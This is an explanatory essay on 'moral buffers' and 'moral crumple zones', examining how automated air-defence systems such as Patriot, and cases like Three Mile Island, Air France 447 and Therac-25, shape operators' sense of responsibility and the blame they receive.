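# Moral buffers and moral crumple zones: the operator with seconds to approve a weapon's shot

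## What an operator is asked to do in the seconds before a weapon fires

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the soldiers who ran the US Army's Patriot batteries had ten seconds to veto a shot the system's computer had worked out. Mary Cummings (2006) gives this figure in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, citing the Army's own account of the campaign. Patriot is a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Like other weapons in its family, most of them air and missile defences, it finds and classifies targets automatically and leaves a person seconds to approve or stop the shot. Critics claim that this person hardly judges the shot at all and is there mostly to take the blame when it is wrong.

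The criticism is based on two ideas. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, uses "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets its user feel less responsible for the harm done through it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little control over an automated system but bears the blame when it fails, by analogy with the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. A moral buffer would affect how the operator thinks before the shot, while a moral crumple zone concerns how other people judge the operator afterwards. Whether either idea fits depends a good deal on what the operator's job involves.

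### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the decision to fire at a particular target and the firing itself. The operator is the person at the console who approves, stops or carries out the engagement. The commander is the officer with authority over it, who may also be the operator. In a Patriot battery, the console is in a shelter on a five-ton truck. *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* (White), a US Air Force report from a battery in the Gulf region, lists the crew inside as a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. Above them, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority grants or withholds permission to fire. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience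 of Patriot and similar systems.

The radar first sends out pulses and detects an echo that stands out from the clutter of ground and weather. A single echo gives little more than a position, so the system joins successive echoes into a path, which operators call a track. From the track, the computer calculates the object's speed, height and heading and, for a ballistic missile, where it will come down. From then on the crew works only with the track, shown on a screen as a symbol with some numbers beside it, and never sees the object itself.

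Classification means working out whether the object is an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar itself. Identification means working out whose it is, usually through a coded radio exchange in which the battery transmits a challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Flight corridors and reports from other units add evidence, much of which comes from outside the battery. An officer whom White quotes explains that higher echelons tell the battery what is and is not a threat. A mistake in classification can also lead to a mistake in identification, since few people would look for a friendly pilot in an object that the computer has labelled a ballistic missile.

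Someone then has to decide whether the object is hostile, whether the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a unit may fire) make it a valid target, and whether to fire. In Hawley's chart of the cycle, the operator can still abort the missile while it is in flight.

Accounts differ slightly on how much of this the machine does. A corporal in White's report says the radar detects, identifies, classifies and tracks objects, and also guides the missile. Hawley says the radar detects and classifies them, while people add outside information and context. In both accounts, the operator receives a track that is already labeled and mainly has to find out whether the label is wrong.

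### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, as Hawley explains, the system will not fire until the operator authorises the engagement, which is called management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement, which is called management by exception.

Consent and exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator freezes or runs out of time to finish checking, under consent the incoming object gets through, and if it was a missile, people on the ground may die. Under exception the battery fires, and if the object was a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. Neither default is safe in general, and the choice between them depends on which mistake is more likely and which is worse.

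Writers on these weapons also describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". By Hawley's definitions, people in the loop keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions, while people on the loop set goals, monitor a system that runs itself, and step in when necessary. Consent roughly matches "in the loop" and exception roughly matches "on the loop", but Hawley's terms describe the running of the whole system, whereas consent and exception concern the last step before the shot. An operator can have full power to consent to a shot without having taken part in anything that led up to it.

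*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a fictional case of this kind. A naval officer sees a fast attack craft on her screen with a confidence score of 94 per cent and a recommendation to engage. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other six per cent contains, and she approves the strike. The essay describes her as "in the loop in name only", although nothing could have fired without her. She had a nominal veto, one that exists on paper but that the person lacks the time, information or authority to use with judgement. The scene is not evidence about real crews, but Hawley makes a similar complaint from experience. US policy requires "positive human control" over such systems, and he says developers and users treat the requirement as met even when it amounts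 to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode is nearly all-or-none, since operators have few chances to influence how the system chooses and engages targets once it is on.

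*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a finer scale than the two modes, with ten levels. It builds on Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
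| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts once a fixed time has passed | May veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | May ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | May never learn of it |
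| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Has no part |

On the scale, a weapon under management by consent (level 5) waits for a person to approve the shot, while one under management by exception (level 6) fires unless a person intervenes. These levels describe only the choice of action. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Patriot in semi-automatic mode is at level 5 for choosing an action and much higher for gathering and analysing information.

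Cummings and Bruni (2009), in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, divide a decision into three roles, each with its own five-level scale. A moderator keeps the process moving, a generator produces possible solutions, and a decider picks one. In automatic mode, the Patriot computer sets the pace and produces the only solution, and the operator shares only the decider's role. This seems to describe the job better than "level 6" does, because it shows where the operator's authority stops.

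The scale also helps clarify which weapons are autonomous, meaning that, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human action. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that a system which finds a target and presents it to an operator who can decide whether to engage is not autonomous as such, even if it used machine learning to find the target. A Level 5 system is therefore not autonomous. Level 6 is harder to classify because the interface still lets the operator watch the system and override it, the two means of control that Puscas stresses, but if the operator does neither, the weapon selects and engages by itself.

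### A time budget

The time for the decision is what remains after physics and procedure have taken their share. Let *D* be the distance at which the radar detects a missile, *d* the distance at which the interceptor must meet it, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed, and *p* the time that tracking, identification and reporting take. Then

decision time = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u* − *p*

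This example uses invented figures to show how the decision time is calculated. A missile flies straight at the battery at 300 metres per second. The radar detects it at 24 kilometres, and the interceptor, which averages 900 metres per second, has to meet it at 6 kilometres. The missile takes 60 seconds to cover the 18 kilometres between those points. The interceptor takes just under 7 seconds to reach the meeting point, so it must launch about 53 seconds after detection. If tracking, identification and reporting take 35 seconds, the operator has about 18 seconds to decide.

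Small changes in the inputs greatly change the time left to the operator. If the missile is a tenth faster, the 18 seconds become 13. If a hill hides it until it is 20 kilometres away, 5 seconds remain. An 18-second radio delay uses up the whole window. Under consent, the battery then does not fire in time, while under exception it fires without anyone having looked.

Published figures for the real system are hard to compare because they measure different intervals. Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* gives roughly 90 seconds for the whole sequence of detecting and engaging a FROG-7, a short-range missile that Iraq fired in 2003. The control officer in White's report speaks of "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. Cummings reports ten seconds, but only for vetoing a solution that the computer has already reached. ARI gives under ten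 seconds from detection to impact for the British Tornado jet that a Patriot shot down in 2003, but it cites no source, so the figure can't be relied on.

In the invented case, the operator has 18 seconds to read the track, compare it with any radio reports, and approve or stop the shot. The quickest way to decide is to accept the computer's label. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer as correct without looking for evidence against it.

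### Five senses of responsibility

Much of the dispute about operators comes from the word "responsible", which has several easily confused meanings. In another invented case, a lieutenant sits at the console of a battery in automatic mode. The computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and gives her ten seconds to veto the shot. She spends them trying to reach battalion headquarters by radio, the battery fires, and the pilot dies.

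The operator is causally responsible for the death because her veto would have prevented it. The engineers who wrote the classification rules, the commander who chose the automatic mode and perhaps a faulty transponder in the aircraft also helped to cause it. Many people and things can therefore share causal responsibility for the same death.

She also had a duty to watch the tracks and stop a wrong shot. The commander had to choose a mode that suited the air traffic, and the manufacturer had to test the software.

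How much blame the operator deserves depends on what she could have known and done. She deserves none if nothing on the screen or the radio could have shown her within ten seconds that the label was wrong, although she was one of the causes and the duty was hers. If the display showed a friendly reply and she ignored it, she deserves a good deal of blame.

Liability is a legal question. A military court might convict the operator of neglecting her duty, or find that no offence covers what she did. Her government might owe the pilot's family compensation even if no individual was at fault. Legal liability and deserved blame often go together, but a legal system can impose a penalty or a payment on other grounds.

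Finally, she may have to answer for the shot by explaining and justifying her actions to a board of inquiry. She can do this fully and still be cleared of blame. Cummings draws on psychologists who define accountability in much this way, as having to explain and justify one's judgements.

The critics' claim combines several of these senses. They hold that the operator has the duty and must answer for the outcome, and that other people then blame her more than she deserves. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody deserves blame, and it can exist even when somebody had the duty and somebody has to answer. How responsible the lieutenant feels is a separate matter. She may feel guilt over a death she could not have prevented, or very little over one she could have. A moral buffer is supposed to weaken this feeling.

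## Moral buffer: how an interface can weaken the sense of responsibility

The idea of a moral buffer came out of work on missiles that a controller can redirect after launch. Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, used the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk as her case study, a cruise missile that its controller can retarget with a mouse click. She worried that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon could weaken the controller's sense of responsibility, so that people would decide faster and think less about the consequences. Cummings (2004), in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, considered weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms, in which people are even further from each decision.

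Cummings's 2006 paper defines a moral buffer as "a form of distancing and compartmentalization" that "allows people to morally and ethically distance themselves from their actions". It works through an artefact or process, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation. Cummings claims only that an interface may create a buffer, and she is concerned with officers who have the authority to choose targets. She fears that they will redirect a missile within minutes, whereas older weapons required months of planning. Air defence operators have even less time than these officers, with only seconds to approve a shot.

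The psychologist Albert Bandura had described a similar idea, "moral disengagement", in which people switch off their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. Cummings calls her idea related but not the same. Disengagement happens within the person, whereas a buffer is a thing or procedure between the person and the harm, and it can make disengagement easier. On her account, an interface could weaken an operator's sense of responsibility even if the operator had no wish to do wrong. Her account also makes the interface's designers, for whom she wrote the paper, partly responsible for the problem.

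### How a buffer might work

Cummings treats distance as a key element of the moral buffer. The distance can be physical, as when US forces in Iraq used missiles with a range of more than 1,000 miles. Emotional distance fits a Patriot crew better, because the crew's own battery may be the target. It can come from seeing the enemy as less than human, or from what the military psychologist Dave Grossman calls mechanical distance, where a soldier sees the enemy through a video screen or thermal sight. Cummings accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that supplies it to make killing more palatable.

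People may also treat the machine as an agent. According to research that Cummings cites, this happens with systems that act without human intervention and give their operators little feedback. Airline pilots ask about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" A machine that seems to act by itself can also seem to be at fault. Friedman and Millet interviewed 29 computer science students and found that even these experienced users held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The interviews recorded the students' opinions, not how anyone felt after making a decision with a computer's help.

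*Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which wording changed how people assigned responsibility. Participants read about an AI system that had caused harm. Some read that "Dr. AI" had given the advice, others that someone had used the system to advise. The effect was strongest among people with little experience of such systems. The participants were judging somebody else's case, so the result bears more on how outsiders see an operator than on how the operator feels.

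People can come to see a machine that is usually right as an authority. Cummings's example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a scoring system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Doctors regard it as a good predictor for groups of patients but not for individuals, and its designers recommended it only for consultation. Overworked staff who have repeatedly seen it make accurate recommendations might still start to treat its output as the default. They could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Cummings presents this as a possibility and names no hospital where it happened.

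People also feel less responsible in groups, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suggests that the computer may become another member of the group, so that people hand some of the responsibility to it as well as to each other. She concludes that designers should involve as few people as possible in a decision. By that standard, a Patriot engagement involves too many people, counting the crew and the headquarters. Each of them could assume that someone else has checked the track, although each could also catch a mistake that the others missed. Cummings adds that researchers do not yet understand social loafing well in groups that act through computers.

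Cummings's last example is a tool for planning military missions that used a cheerful cartoon dog for its help feature. She argues that such an innocuous figure could make people feel more detached when planning certain death. She considers the objection that the dog might relieve a stressful job, but answers that making the task more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress. She has no evidence that the dog changed anybody's plans. The mission planner and the hospital doctor normally have time to deliberate, and a buffer could weaken that deliberation, but an operator with ten seconds has much less of it to weaken.

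### Milgram, Grossman and the effect of distance

Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s as evidence that remoteness makes people more willing to do harm. An experimenter told participants, who thought they were helping with a memory study, to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The learner was Milgram's accomplice. Cummings reports that 70 per cent of participants refused when they could see the learner, but only 35 per cent did when he was out of contact.

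*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists how many participants went to 450 volts in each version of the experiment. These figures show that one of Cummings's percentages belongs to a different situation.

| Where the learner was | Participants who stopped before 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, not crying out | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| In another room, crying out | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
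| Close by in the same room | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Close by, with the participant holding his hand to the shock plate | 28 of 40 | 70% |

The 70 per cent comes from the version in which participants had to touch the learner. When the learner only sat close by, 60 per cent stopped. Distance still has a large effect, but it is 25 percentage points rather than the 35 that Cummings's figures imply. The learner's cries from the next room made almost no difference, so knowing that someone is in pain seems to have much less effect than being near him.

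Milgram also ran a version closer to the operator's position under management by exception. An accomplice gave the shocks while the participant only read out the test questions, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. In another version, participants chose the strength of the shocks themselves, and only one of 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was again in another room. This suggests that distance alone did not make people willing to hurt a stranger. It seems to have mattered because someone was pressing them to continue.

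Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that the learner's proximity and the indirectness of the participant's role both helped predict who would go on to 450 volts. They also mention archival research that found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's public account and how he ran the experiments. Even if accurate, the counts measure only what people did under pressure, not how responsible they felt.

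Grossman ranks types of combat by how strongly soldiers resist killing in them, from hand-to-hand fighting, where resistance is high, to bombing and artillery, where it is low. In Cummings's summary, he finds virtually no refusals to fire from a distance and significant numbers at close quarters. Her version of the ranking has no units, so it cannot show how much resistance a screen removes. Distance may also not be the only reason gunners rarely refuse. A gun crew works as a team under supervision, and a gunner who will not fire has to say so in front of the others, while a rifleman can aim high.

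In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander accepts Grossman's claim for artillery, naval guns and bombers, but not for drones, because their cameras bring the crew psychologically close to the target. He cites a former wing commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the centre of American drone operations, who said that the fighting was "not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away", which is roughly the distance from a crew member's eyes to the screen.

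### Experiments with cadets and officers

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how responsible people feel when a machine advises them and they have only seconds to decide. The participants, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In others, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

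Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the rest. In some trials, an AI system gave them a recommendation after they had read the scenario and before they chose. After deciding, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = .002 and *p* = .01). In the morally difficult scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the rating from 73.8 to 70.3. Cummings's theory predicts decreases like these, but they are small. Six points is 3 per cent of the 200-point scale, and participants with AI advice still placed themselves much nearer to "fully responsible" than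 to the midpoint. Salatino and colleagues report no matching change in how often participants attacked, though participants could have chosen different targets without attacking more or less often.

The experiment compares AI advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether the ratings fell because the advice came from a computer or whether advice from anyone would have lowered them. Earlier laboratory work gives some reason to doubt that the effect is specific to computers. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites one experiment in which people obeyed robots about as much as human authorities, and another in which they sometimes trusted moral advice from an AI as much as advice from a person. If a sergeant's advice lowers the sense of responsibility as much as a computer's does, the buffer comes more from sharing a decision than from the interface.

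*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, describes a similar task in which cadets and officers also received AI recommendations, some of them obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable advice, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under time pressure, yet their sense of responsibility appeared to recover when its advice was wrong. Such a recovery depends on noticing the error, which was easy in the experiment. But a friendly aircraft that a computer has labelled as a missile may look just like a missile on the display.

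The findings also fit older work on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling the effects of one's actions. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Berberian and colleagues as evidence that people feel less responsible when a system has more autonomy. Lo Bue and colleagues cite the same study, along with three from 2025, to support what they call a "responsibility shift". They also co-wrote the three newer studies, so much of the recent evidence comes from a single research group.

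### Distress among drone crews

The studies that Alexander reports do not support the idea that a screen takes away the moral weight of killing. If it did, drone crews should suffer less from killing than pilots who fly over the battlefield. Otto and Webber found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in diagnoses of post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety. Saini, Raju and Chali cite several studies in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than crews of manned aircraft.

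Filler suggests in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that watching targets for long periods in high definition, and then seeing the lethal results, brings crews closer to the people they kill.

However, a diagnosis does not show what someone felt when firing, and Otto and Webber mention other strains of the job. Alexander also quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks many troops who fight at a distance feel detached at the time and face what they did only long after their service, if at all. A buffer might therefore weaken an operator's sense of responsibility only temporarily.

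A drone crew may watch a man for hours, while an air defence operator sees only a symbol for a few seconds. The distress of drone crews is therefore good evidence that not every screen creates a buffer, but weak evidence about screens that never show a person. Together with Milgram's results, that distress suggests that an operator's distance from the target matters less than whether the display makes the people who would be harmed seem real.

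### Guilt for what the machine does

Alexander expects operators to feel responsible even for what an autonomous weapon does without them. He calls this "moral enmeshment" and draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a user and a tool form a single acting unit. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. Alexander applies this to a Marine with a rifle and to an operator with an autonomous weapon, but concedes that the argument is open to attack. Its main weakness is that it concerns what counts as the agent, and an operator could belong to such a unit without feeling guilty about anything it does.

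Alexander's next argument, like Cummings's, starts from the observation that people treat machines as agents. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned some of them with funeral-like rituals and, in rare cases, risked their own lives to protect them. Cummings expects people who treat a machine as an agent to blame it, while Alexander expects them to feel bound to it and share its guilt. The two predictions are compatible, because soldiers can blame human comrades and still feel bound to them. It is less clear that a crew would grow attached to classification software, which nobody carries into danger or brings back damaged.

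Alexander's most persuasive argument draws on the literature on moral luck, which asks how people can be judged morally for things outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a special regret, and other people would think something was wrong with him if he did not. The lieutenant in the earlier invented case, whose battery shot down a friendly aircraft, is in much the same position. But this regret comes after the death. She might feel little responsibility while a track is only a symbol and a great deal once she learns that there was a pilot, so the same person could experience both a moral buffer and enmeshment.

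The ethicist Jai Galliott, whom Alexander quotes, adds that a system may harm its operators by limiting their power to oversee a killing. An operator with only a nominal veto could suffer from watching a wrong shot she had no real chance to stop. Alexander describes his article as a theoretical exploration, and his nearest evidence is the research on drone crews.

### Commanders who surrender their judgement

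Filler focuses more on commanders than on operators. Layers of computation, confidence scores and formal checks can work as what he calls a "moral car wash", after which leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". If a system predicts an attack with high confidence, a commander may feel that the technology has compelled the response, and the algorithm becomes a "synthetic scapegoat". The division of labour adds to this effect and extends Cummings's point about groups to a whole organisation, because the people who handle the data, the classification, the score and the recommendation can each think of themselves as technicians.

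Filler wants commanders to exercise control earlier, through testing, limits on where and how a system may operate, and the decision to switch it on. He dismisses stopping a weapon in mid-flight as a fantasy. That is too strong for Patriot, whose operators can abort a missile after launch, though they have little time to find a reason to. He also warns that a commander who rejects a more discriminating system to keep a clean conscience accepts avoidable deaths.

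His chapter is an argument and doesn't test how commanders feel or decide. But it suggests that a moral buffer could do more damage when a commander puts a battery into automatic mode than when an operator approves a shot at the console. The commander may have hours to study the air traffic and the risk to friendly aircraft, and could skip that deliberation because of the system's reputation.

### From a weaker feeling to a worse decision

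An operator may approve a bad shot because automation bias leads her to believe the computer's label, or because a moral buffer makes her feel that checking the label is not her job. The two effects may be connected, since Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer automation errors.

Having to answer to somebody is different from feeling responsible, however. The Brussels experiment did not test whether participants who felt less responsible checked less carefully. In *Split-Second Decisions*, AI advice lowered participants' sense of responsibility and increased wrong choices, but the first effect may not have caused the second. Participants in both experiments chose whether to attack, so neither experiment tested management by exception, the arrangement in which it is easiest to let a wrong shot happen.

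The shortage of time also limits what a stronger sense of responsibility could achieve. Suppose two operators see the same wrong label for ten seconds, and nothing on the display or the radio contradicts it. An operator who feels fully responsible has the same reason to let the shot go ahead as one who feels no responsibility at all. At the console, a moral buffer can change the outcome only if evidence of the mistake is available and the operator has time to look for it.

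## Moral crumple zone: how blame for a system falls on its operator

If a shot turns out to be wrong, other people will judge the operator, whatever she felt at the console. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines this later judgement, and uses the term for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior" of an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the operator.

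The definition combines two claims, that blame falls on the operator and that the operator gets more of it than she should. Anyone can check the first claim against headlines, inquiries and verdicts. The second depends on how much control the operator had. Elish offers no measure of control, so each case needs its own argument. Elish adds that the operator may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally", so it can happen without anyone planning it.

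### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea began in aviation law. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, asked what happened to legal responsibility as autopilots took over more of the flying. Journalists had written about the early machines almost as replacements for pilots. When an American military aircraft controlled by punched cards crossed the Atlantic in 1947, *Time* magazine called its equipment "the Brain" and reported that the crew played cards and read books. Elish and Hwang found that courts fitted autopilots into existing law with little disruption, rather than starting to hold designers responsible for accidents. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and judges have consistently upheld it.

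In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, an airliner flew into a mountain, and the plaintiffs argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned of the danger. In *Klein v. United States*, a small aircraft crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not engaging the autopilot. Manufacturers sometimes lost, as in *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, where an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. But a crash usually destroys such evidence, and two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers.

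Elish and Hwang call the operator in this position a "liability sponge", someone who bears the liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to. They suggest that pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everybody except the pilot, who has less power than the airline or the manufacturer. They also cite historians who have found that people tend to overestimate machines and underestimate humans.

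The lawsuits support this only in part. The autopilot in *Klein* was switched off, so the pilot was not taking the blame for a machine's failure. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a faulty autopilot threw an aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, but the airline had to defend the claim, not the pilot. A company may therefore absorb the liability when someone sues for damages. Accident investigations give better evidence about individuals. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed most accidents of American carriers between 1978 and 1990 to pilot or crew error. Its 1994 review acknowledged that other human, mechanical and environmental factors typically contributed to such accidents.

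Elish presented the wider idea in April 2016 at We Robot, a conference on law and technology. In her abstract (University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*), she uses "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone" for the same thing and promises examples from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. In a version for the general public that June, Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she describes pilots as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

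By 2019, Elish had dropped warfare from the case studies and added the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car. The conference abstract describes the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, whereas the article says only that the human bears it. The later wording is easier to defend because a headline or a verdict can show who took the blame but not what the system's designers intended.

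### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. This water draws heat from the water around the reactor core. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, jammed open, and let cooling water drain away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it.

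The operators faced many alarms at once. No instrument directly measured the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press reported that the operators had made a small accident much worse because they did not know the state of the reactor. Its report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it unusually difficult to control. Elish also discusses managers outside the control room, who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and had told workers to test the valves, and document the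 tests, in ways that saved time and money.

The official inquiry is a less clear example. A presidential commission described problems throughout the system and made better control-room design one of its main recommendations, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish cites this sentence as evidence for her view, although "human failures" could include those of managers and designers. The popular story was simpler and lasted longer. In a television documentary 20 years later, a journalist still maintained that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

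### Air France Flight 447

In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without a speed reading, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched from "Normal Law" to "Alternate Law", a mode in which they no longer override pilot actions that would stall the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up.

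One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. Neither man could feel through his stick what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the wings met the air at 41 degrees, the computer rejected the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

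French investigators found a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news outlets focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots also directs blame towards pilots. Under American guidance for small aeroplanes, an autopilot must leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction during climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres or an approach to land. Elish and Hwang know of no study that supports these times. The guidance does not cover airliners, so it illustrates the regulators' approach rather than the exact rule for an Airbus. An autopilot that hands over within its limits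 counts as having worked, even if the pilots are badly placed to take over. Regulators certify the autopilot as equipment but do not certify how well it and the pilots work together. If an accident results from how they work together, the pilots are the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Weapon designers could reason the same way. If the specification allows the operator ten seconds to veto a shot and the console provides them, the console has met its specification, and any wrong shot looks like the operator's failure.

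Flight 447 is a weaker example of limited control, however, because the pilots were flying the aircraft themselves once the autopilot had disconnected. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she argues that automation had left them unprepared. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly by hand. This shifts some of the blame from the pilots to the people who designed the aircraft and the training, but not all of it.

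### Therac-25 and the conditions for the pattern

Elish does not expect every automated system to produce a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered it again. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* attributed a fatal dose to "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

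Elish compares the machine with her two main cases to find out why the technicians escaped blame.

| Case | What the operators could know | Whether the system worked as designed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | That something was wrong, but not what | Yes, in Elish's view | Within days |
| Air France 447 | Enough to respond, though they were badly placed to use it | Yes, after the speed sensors failed | Within days |
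| Therac-25 | Nothing, unless a patient complained of pain | No, because of a software error | Nearly two years after the first overdose |

She therefore expects the pattern when an accident gets immediate publicity, when the operator seemed to have a chance to prevent it, and when the machine worked as its designers intended. By the time the public heard about the Therac-25, investigators had spent months on the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. She also allows that an egregious product defect may protect the operator from blame.

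The Therac-25 differs from the other cases in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Three Mile Island also fits the third condition only loosely, because a valve jammed there. Still, the conditions suggest that the operator of an air defence battery would be blamed for a wrong shot, because her veto makes it look as though she could have stopped it. If the computer correctly followed poor classification rules, there may also be no obvious malfunction to blame instead.

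### The limits Elish sets

Elish writes about how the public perceives blame, particularly in America, rather than about theories of legal liability. She suggests, though, that these perceptions can influence official reports and legal decisions. Her cases are civilian, so the article alone cannot establish how armies or military courts treat operators.

She also accepts that operators can be at fault. She writes that their actions at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to looking at those actions in isolation. She credits automation with making air travel much safer and is not arguing against it. She uses the concept to describe what happens to operators when there is a gap in accountability, not to explain why such gaps arise. She thinks it involves more than scapegoating because the structure of a system can direct the blame.

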